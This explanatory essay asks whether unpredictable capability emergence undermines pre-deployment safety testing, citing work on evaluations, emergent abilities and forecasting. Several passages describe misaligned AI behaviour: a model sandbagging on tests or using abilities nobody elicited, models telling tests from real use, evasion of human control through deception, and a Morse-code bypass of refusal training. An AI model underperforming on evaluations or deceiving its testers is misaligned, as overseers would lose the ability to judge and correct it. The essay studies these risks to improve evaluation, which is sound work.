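# Does unpredictable capability emergence undermine pre-deployment testing as a safety strategy?

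## The argument against testing before release, and the reply

Pre-deployment testing measures an AI model's abilities and behaviour before its release. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests to decide whether and how to release a model. The usual objection is that nobody can test for an ability that nobody foresees. Language models have repeatedly gained skills that their developers did not predict, and a test written in advance may miss them. The usual reply is that testers only need to establish an upper limit on the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe, not foresee everything a model can do.

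Developers train a model, a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters, on huge amounts of text and other data. Because they do not program its skills by hand, they then have to find out what it has learned. A capability is what a model can do when prompted and equipped well, whether or not it usually does it. Emergence is the appearance, in larger or better-trained models, of an ability that was not visible in earlier models or predicted from them.

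### From a threat to a release decision

Suppose a company has just trained a new model, and its testers begin by naming a threat. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gives four examples: a model that lets a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, one that mass-produces disinformation tailored to each reader, one that can attack computer systems with catastrophic effect, and one that evades human control through deception.

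The testers then build a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether the model could help cause that kind of harm. They cannot let a model carry out a real attack, so they use stand-ins such as exam questions or practice targets for hacking. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, describes how an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself to new machines and gather resources without human help. The group split this into smaller tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, and hiring people online for simple jobs.

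A language model on its own only produces text, so the group placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. Researchers call such a program a "scaffold", and they use "elicitation" to mean the whole effort to draw out a model's best performance.

A test score does little to guide the release decision until the developer has set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add safeguards or hold back release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) contained an unusually clear rule. OpenAI rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model to users only if it was rated medium or below after safeguards. It could not continue developing a model rated critical. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, vetting users and releasing it in stages. Most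 of these work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. If it releases open weights, which anyone can download, it cannot take the model back.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on this procedure has four premises:

1. Testers check the abilities they have listed.
2. New abilities arise suddenly, or off the list.
3. A test can show that an ability is present, but not that it is absent.
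4. Harm can come before anyone discovers the ability.

If all four hold, a model can pass every test and still be dangerous on the day of its release.

The first premise rests partly on the number of tasks a general-purpose model might do, which is so large that Anderljung and colleagues call testing for all of them nearly impossible. Testers have to choose, and they choose based on what they already know. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4, and acknowledged that the way it found them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. The premise is too strong if taken literally, because OpenAI also asked GPT-4o's outside testers for "exploratory capability discovery", an open-ended search for things the model could do. But such a search covers only a sample of the possible tasks, and its success depends on the testers' imagination. In *What AI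 evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) imagined a language model that had also trained on genomic data and could spot biological threats that humans would miss. This hypothetical example shows why hiring more experts may not be enough to find every dangerous capability.

The classic source for the second premise is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. When developers increase parameters, data and computation in the right proportions, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which they can extend to models they have not yet built. Performance on a particular task may not follow that curve, because any single task is a tiny slice of everything the model predicts. The paper compares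 this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than conditions on a given day.

Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues worried that a harmful skill might emerge the same way, with no sign of it in the smaller models. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or a product of the scoring.

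Anderljung and colleagues framed this worry as a problem for regulators and called it the "unexpected capabilities problem". Their version also includes abilities that appear after release without new training by the developer. Customers can train a model further on their own data, give it a search engine or a calculator, or find better ways to prompt it. *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks*, which argues for more testing, acknowledges that new capabilities at the research frontier are "often unforeseen by their developers".

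Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the clearest statement of the third premise. They argued that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, but that when a model fails, the tester may simply have used the wrong prompt, too few tools or too little additional training. No principled method exists for telling whether the tester has drawn out the model's best performance, so test results give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound.

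The GPT-4 tests illustrate the difficulty. The Alignment Research Center found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources, but the group tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer inputs and solve some problems better. The group also could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote that the group would need to test the released version and train it further before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" of it.

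On the fourth premise, some discoveries do seem to require release. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: "You have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do. Discovery then has to happen faster than the model spreads. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites. The leak is evidence of how fast a model can spread, but nobody had found a catastrophic ability in LLaMA, so it is not evidence of how much damage the leak of a model with such an ability would do.

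None of these authors goes as far as concluding from these premises that developers learn nothing when a model passes a test. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations are valuable but should not be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe. Anderljung and colleagues drew almost the opposite lesson from unpredictability. They argued that because developers cannot work out a model's abilities in advance, regulators should insist on more testing before release.

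### Three kinds of surprise

The word "unexpected" covers three different situations, and a tester's remedy for one may be useless against another.

A jump in level occurs when an ability that testers already track improves much faster than expected. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at addition rose from 8% to 80% between one model size and the next. Testing at shorter intervals may help with this kind of surprise.

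An unlisted ability is one that no tester had thought to check for. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised to find that language models could increasingly work as simple recommendation systems, a use researchers had seldom studied in such models. Running the existing tests more often would not have revealed it.

An under-elicited ability is one that a model already had at testing but showed only later, with better prompts, tools or more computation. For example, users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step could make the same model much better at solving problems. Testers can address this by trying harder to elicit abilities, although they cannot be sure when they have done enough.

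Some well-known surprises belong to none of these groups. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. It looks more like a gap in the model's training to refuse than a new ability.

### The reply: bounding the risk

Defenders of testing accept that models will surprise their makers, but deny that most surprises matter for a decision about catastrophic risk. Their reply has three steps.

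Only a few routes lead to catastrophe, and a model that unexpectedly learns to add or to recommend films does not open any of them. Testers therefore need a complete list of routes, which is far shorter than a list of abilities, and much of the knowledge they need to write it is about weapons and computer networks, not AI. Some routes also have obstacles outside the model. OpenAI noted that anyone building an unconventional weapon would still need restricted materials and laboratory equipment, so access to GPT-4 was not enough. Barnett and Thiergart object that the list may be incomplete, because attackers or the AI systems themselves may find routes that nobody has considered. An unlisted ability weakens the reply only if it opens such a route or offers a new way to follow a known one.

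Each route also requires component skills, which testers can measure separately. A model that cannot set up software on a server cannot copy itself to one. Rule-out tests apply this logic by using tasks where failure is evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. This weakens the third premise, since failing an easy and necessary step is better evidence that the ability is absent than failing the whole task. The main doubt is whether the model will continue to lack the skill. Models can pick up skills from material in the prompt, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model that narrowly fails at every component might acquire enough of them this way.

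The last step is to leave a safety margin between the level at which developers act and the higher level they think dangerous. Developers test again before the model or its successor could cross that margin. They often space their tests by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and roughly measures how far one model is ahead of another.

A little algebra makes the condition exact. Imagine that one scale measures the ability in question. Let T be the level at which the developer acts and D the level that is dangerous, so that the safety margin is D − T. Let e be the amount by which testers underestimate the model, and j the most that its ability can rise before the next test. A model that scores below T today stays below D until the next test as long as

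e + j ≤ D − T.

Real abilities do not fall on a single scale, and no developer knows e or j precisely, but the inequality shows where the two sides disagree. Under-elicited abilities make e larger, and jumps in level make j larger. If an ability is not listed, no one has defined a scale for measuring it.

If the threshold is 40 and the danger level is 60, the margin of 20 points covers an underestimate of 5 and a rise of 10, but not a rise of 72, the size of the jump in addition. That jump, however, was between two GPT-3 models, the larger of which had more than 13 times as many parameters as the smaller. Tests at closer intervals will catch a steep rise on the way up if it is continuous, but no interval is short enough if ability rises in a single step. The 8% score was arguably an early warning of a continuous rise. The reply therefore depends more on how much ability rises between tests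 than on whether anyone predicted the rise.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the margin can fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the developer assumed, so that the model crosses it between two tests. Or the two may appear together because a common cause, such as a better elicitation method, raises both. They consider the assumption that the gap is large enough poorly supported. Anderljung and colleagues recommend practices that would make failure less likely: testing partway through training as well as at the end, avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations, and reassessing risk when new information appears after release.

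The other half of the inequality, the underestimate e, depends on who might misuse the model. Testers need to be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do, but they don't need to find everything. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, because testers can use a version that has not been trained to refuse and can train it for the dangerous task. Both think current tests fall well short of this standard. Testers also lose their advantage when a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, and they may never match a state's intelligence service.

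A model pursuing its own aims is a harder case, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, or deliberately do badly on a test (known as sandbagging). It could also do damage inside the company, so some critics think release is the wrong moment to test. The reply is therefore most convincing when the model stays on its developer's servers and the attackers have modest skill.

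### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Benchmarks, or standardised sets of test tasks, often seem to overstate how useful a model will be in practice, while tests for dangerous abilities may understate what it can do. The report is the nearest thing to an official view. More than 100 experts reviewed the evidence for it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, but it does not state those governments' positions or make policy recommendations.

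Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. First, many tests do not measure what they are meant to measure; a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question, for example. Second, good scores fail to predict behaviour in use. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed similar. Third, models have so many uses that testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. Much of this evidence concerns reliability and ordinary behaviour, so it bears only indirectly on whether testers can set an upper limit on a catastrophic ability. Bengio and colleagues also find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which threatens the reply more directly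 because dangerous abilities could go undetected.

Companies have already had to act under this uncertainty. In 2025, several could not rule out from their tests that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. This is close to what the reply recommends, because the companies treated the unresolved risk as a reason for precaution. It also means the decision to release rested on the safeguards as much as on the tests.

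*The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants in April 2025, takes a similar position. Song and colleagues, who spoke as individuals, wanted risk assessments to trigger specific action when a system crosses a threshold, but wrote that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". The phrase "not yet" suggests that better tests could be sufficient, whereas Barnett and Thiergart think that no amount of extra testing can supply an upper bound as long as testers only observe what a model does. Song and colleagues call for more efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed abilities, and expect that more precise measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

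### Which case tests which premise

Nine cases from 2022 to 2026 supply evidence on these points.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The 2022 measurements of sudden abilities | Premise 2: do abilities arise suddenly? |
| Forecasts made before a model's training | Premise 2: can developers predict a new model's abilities? |
| The jump in hacking ability in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Premises 2 and 4: can testers find a large jump before release? |
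| One model scoring higher with better elicitation | Premise 3: how far can a low score understate ability? |
| Biology and AI-research tests | Premise 3: when is a low score evidence of absence? |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to 2026 | Premise 2, and the reply's margins: how early and how often must developers test? |
| Replays of real conversations | Premise 1: can testers get beyond their own list? |
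| Old ciphers, game code and internet cryptography | Premises 1 and 2: who finds unlisted abilities, and when? |
| The 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Premise 4: does discovery after release come too late? |

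## The 2022 measurements of sudden abilities, and whether the jumps are real

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of earlier results similar to GPT-3's leap in three-digit addition. They defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and most later researchers use this definition. As model size increases, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some critical size, then climbs well above it. Wei, Tay and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models.

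### Where scores left chance level

Wei and colleagues drew their main examples from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They measured size mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

One test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. LaMDA stayed close to zero until the version with 68 billion parameters, which took about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

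Scores that stay flat as models grow do not necessarily indicate a limit, as a third test, Word in Context, shows. The largest GPT-3 could not beat chance on it, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. But scale alone was enough to raise scores above chance in Google's later model PaLM, which had the same general design and was trained with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

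These critical sizes are rough because the versions of GPT-3 are far apart in size. Wei and colleagues also warned that an ability's critical size is not fixed, since better training data might lower it.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

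Their argument starts from the smooth fall in a model's average error in predicting text, known as its "loss". A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. As the loss falls, the probability p of getting any one token right rises smoothly too. Suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and the scorer gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the model's accuracy is about

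p × p × … × p = p^L.

This curve stays near zero for a long stretch and then rises sharply. If the scorer instead counts wrong tokens in the same outputs, the expected number is about L(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer), the improvement looked gradual. They also generated many more test questions and found that the small models got a few problems right, too few for a short test to detect.

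They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks where researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the target text, and the other gave full credit only when the model's top choice was correct. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the truth, its jumps disappeared.

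Multiple-choice tests need a slightly different explanation, because the answer may be a single token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a hidden score that rises gradually with model size and a test that records success only when the score passes a cut-off. For example, a model may go from failing a question to passing it when the probability it gives the right option rises from 24% to 27%. The benchmark score will jump only if the hidden scores for many questions pass their cut-offs at around the same model size.

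Schaeffer and colleagues also created some jumps deliberately. They trained simple networks to reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about larger models being unpredictable. The paper's claims were more limited. It said that some previously claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, and that nothing in it showed that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

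Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explained too little, because it could not be used to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) questioned whether token edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 might have only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. They also objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had drawn one key graph on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

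### The arithmetic of a 32-step task

The same multiplication applies to any long task in which one mistake ruins the result. If each of 32 steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p³².

| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps | Task length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 14 steps |
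| 98% | 52% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 69 steps |

Between the second and fourth rows, success at each step rises by only 8 percentage points, while success at the whole task rises from 3% to 52%. Someone who saw only the whole-task figures would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is about ln(s)/ln(p). As p approaches 1, ln(p) approaches zero, so small gains in per-step reliability greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

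Sinha and colleagues also tested the formula's assumptions and found that they do not hold for real models. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per step declined as the task went on. The researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns and showed that part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes, which made further mistakes more likely. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not.

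The table shows the shape of the curve, but it is a poor way to calculate a particular model's chances, because a model will do worse than p³² if its errors compound and better if it corrects them.

### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Some jumps remain under a smoother measure, so scoring is not the whole explanation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They compared scores on 12 benchmarks with each model's loss instead of its size. Loss is a fairer basis for comparison because a small model with plenty of good training can beat a larger one. For example, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

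Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the benchmarks. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems), models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option still turned upward at the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of

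(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

and the models did not beat 0.75 until they reached the threshold. Before that they were only becoming less confident in wrong answers. A smooth curve can thus hide a real change, just as an abrupt one can hide steady progress.

Du and colleagues found, however, that scores climbed gradually as the loss fell below the threshold. Developers who assume the earlier flat trend will continue would fail to predict this rise in the next model, but those who test often would be more likely to notice it early. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the study's training data and tokenization method, so another developer could not use it as a warning level.

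Berti and colleagues describe a sharper case. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how many of the facts models learned. The number rose abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mix. Both jumps appeared in the loss itself, which is not an all-or-nothing score.

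### The same training, with and without the ability

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what would happen if a developer trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines things like the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

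They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had failed. As the models grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see either a smooth line or a sudden jump, depending on chance.

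Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored close to 0% on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. With a model three times as large, every run scored at about chance level or better.

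The MMLU result is less dramatic than it sounds, since random guessing scores 25%. The failed runs mostly lacked the ability to answer in multiple-choice form, not knowledge of history or law. The addition experiment is better evidence of a real difference in skill, though it used very small models.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the point in training when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a public set of models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

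The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, the copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of the run. The model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens it draws on, changed at the same time. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into the previous copy, that copy gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence of a change inside the model, because the transplant did not involve the scoring rule. However, the tasks were simple and the models were tiny by today's standards.

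### Jumps during reinforcement learning

After the initial training on text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. All-or-nothing scoring can create a real jump in ability at this stage, because the score is also what the model learns from.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used a family of programming puzzles in an invented language that no model could have seen before. A model with 4 billion parameters failed to solve any of them in 128 attempts each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. The researchers therefore first rewarded it for each test case its program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps it solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

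*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this pattern. As long as a model almost never completes a long task, its few rewards come from lucky guesses, and it learns little from them. Once it succeeds often enough to learn from its successes, it improves faster.

Partial credit was a poor predictor of what the model could learn. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only partial credit throughout training, that score stopped improving after about 100 steps, and the rate of complete solutions was still below 0.01%. The model mastered the task under a different reward, but a tester who saw only the plateau might reasonably have concluded that it had reached its limit.

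### How common real jumps are

Large surveys of ordinary benchmarks show little sign of sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis in which Sun and Wang examined two public collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of the 12 benchmarks. But the random-seed experiments suggest that jumps occur at varying model sizes, and averaging over thousands of different models would smooth them out.

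In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by training their own models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters. Accuracy on 12 common benchmarks followed a smooth curve. When they used the curve to predict the accuracy of larger models, they left out any run that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, because such scores were noisy. Their result therefore applies to abilities that have already begun to show, but the argument about emergence is largely about what happens before then.

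Two papers from late 2026 take a middle position. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, a study of how the loss of small models changes with size, note in passing that well-chosen measures reduce irregular jumps but do not eliminate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, attributes some jumps to scoring and leaves open which of the others reflect a real change inside the model. This position seems right. The best evidence for real jumps comes from small models and narrow tasks, and none of it involves a dangerous ability.

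### What testers should measure

Whether a jump is a "mirage" matters less for safety than one might expect, because many harms are themselves all-or-nothing. A 32-step attack on a computer network may do little damage if it fails at the last step. If small improvements at each step turn a model that almost never completes the attack into one that completes it half the time, the danger rises sharply even though the underlying skill has improved only gradually.

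The mirage result is useful to testers only if they measure the steps. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete a 32-step attack half the time, which requires about 98% success per step. A model with 80% success per step would complete the attack about once in 1,260 attempts, so a test with 100 attempts would usually record no successes. The developer might think it had a safety margin of 50 percentage points, when the model was only 18 points short at each step. Some hacking tests, including those run on Claude Mythos Preview, count completed steps for this reason.

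Testers need to find the hardest step and track it separately, because an average over the steps can hide a large change in how many attacks succeed. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps and 10% of the time at the remaining step, its average is 96%, but it completes only 7% of attacks. If the next model succeeds at the hard step 90% of the time, the average rises to less than 99%, while completed attacks rise to 66%.

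They also need to know whether an attacker could retry a failed step. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and a scaffold lets it detect a failure and make one more independent attempt, its success rate per step rises to 99%. The share of attacks it completes rises from 3% to 72% without any change to the model.

Step-by-step measurement helps less when a step itself appears suddenly, as the repetition task did in Pythia. Testers must also know the steps, so the method does not protect against an ability that nobody has listed. A sudden appearance during training does not prevent testers from finding a listed ability in the finished model, though. The danger is in relying on results from an earlier model, or from a smaller one with the same design. The seed experiments show why even a model of the same size, trained on the same data, may be a poor substitute for the one the developer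 is about to release.

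## Forecasting a model's abilities before it is trained

If developers could predict a model's abilities before training it, they would know which tests to prepare and how soon an ability they are tracking might approach a dangerous level. In the best-known attempt, in 2023, OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's performance on a coding test from the results of much smaller models.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding score

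OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. The first was of GPT-4's loss, its average error in predicting text. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). It measured their loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted the curve

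L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here C is compute and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's loss from its compute, and the prediction was accurate.

A figure for loss does not tell a tester what a model can do, so OpenAI also made a forecast for HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short program in Python. For each small model, it estimated how often the model solved each problem. It then took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the logarithms, and fitted

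−(average log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where α and k are positive numbers estimated from the small models.

Suppose, as an invented example, that all the problems are equally hard, and that a model with a millionth of the planned compute solves them 1% of the time and one with a thousandth solves them 10% of the time. The left-hand side of the formula has halved, from 4.6 to 2.3. The formula implies that it will halve again over the next thousandfold increase in compute, to 1.15, which gives the planned model a pass rate of 32%. Someone with only the two scores might have added another 9 points and guessed 19%, or multiplied by ten again and guessed 100%.

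OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4's training finished, it recorded predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Most of the other forecasts were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

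The formula takes the logarithm of the pass rate, and zero has no logarithm, so it cannot use a problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI hypothesized that the same relationship held for every problem, but could not estimate very low pass rates. This is a serious gap for safety, because a dangerous ability that no existing model shows is more like one of those 15 hardest problems than like the rest.

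Some tasks also did not follow the trend, including Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a past bet was a sensible decision regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. Extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement. OpenAI acknowledged that certain abilities remained hard to predict and said it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before future large training runs.

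### From loss to test scores

Many later methods use two curves, one that predicts loss from compute and another that predicts a test score from loss. Models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, so a forecaster can combine results from models of different sizes to fit the second curve.

The drawback is that an error in the first curve carries over into the second. Krajewski and colleagues, whose Apple study found smooth improvement on 12 common benchmarks, skipped the middle step and predicted accuracy directly from compute. After adjusting for the score a model would get by guessing, they used

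−log(accuracy) = A/C^α,

which is almost the formula OpenAI had used for coding. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more. The average error across the 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points. It was only 0.5 points on a set of science questions, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

These are good forecasts, but they cover a much shorter distance than OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation, and only abilities that the smaller models already show.

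### What the 39% figure means

A few months before the Apple study, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined an earlier project that had trained models of many sizes and tested them on 46 tasks. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved predictably.

They called a task "predictable" if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. They sorted the tasks by the shape of their graphs and gave no numerical cut-off for "close". On the other 28 tasks, performance fell as models improved, changed direction, was too noisy to read, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve.

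Lourie and colleagues described how well a line fitted existing results, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. Some of the 28 tasks might be predictable with a different formula. An S-shaped curve, for example, can be regular, although a forecaster who has seen only its flat beginning cannot tell where the rise will start. A line that fits every existing model may also fail on the next one.

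Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project showed no trend, apparently because its models were too similar in loss. The trend was clearer in the first project, whose models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accepted that better methods might overcome these problems, and limited their claim to current practice.

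Later work answers part of the criticism. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models consistently, which removes some of the accidental differences. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues traced another part of the trouble to poor tuning. A developer must choose settings such as how much to adjust a model's parameters at each step, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. They could not find a reliable curve for loss when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. With 256 combinations they found an accurate one, starting from models with just 4 million parameters. But this fixes only the first of the two curves, and small errors in that curve still grew as they extended it.

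Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked on the second curve in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. The team included all three researchers who produced the 39% figure. They trained a small neural network on records of how other models' scores had changed during training, instead of choosing a formula. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula. The formula had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the true future loss and the network was not.

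However, the network needs data from the first 20% of a training run, so it cannot forecast a model whose training has not started. It could still give testers useful warning during a run that lasts months. Hu and colleagues also found that the usual formula's errors were about four times larger on models that differed in design, size and training data from those used to fit it. A developer that changes its methods should therefore be wary of a curve that predicted its earlier models well.

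### Abilities that small models do not show

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. This is true whether or not the eventual jump is an artefact of scoring. Several methods try to get more information out of the small models.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task (fine-tuning), which made the ability to do it appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They varied the number of training examples, measured how far this moved the point at which the ability appeared, and fit a curve to estimate where that point would lie without fine-tuning.

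They tried this on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the ability, so they could check their predictions. In some cases they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times more compute would perform above chance. That is useful when the next model uses only modestly more compute. But because the method worked only in some cases, a developer deciding whether to skip a dangerous-capability evaluation would need to know in advance that it would work in theirs.

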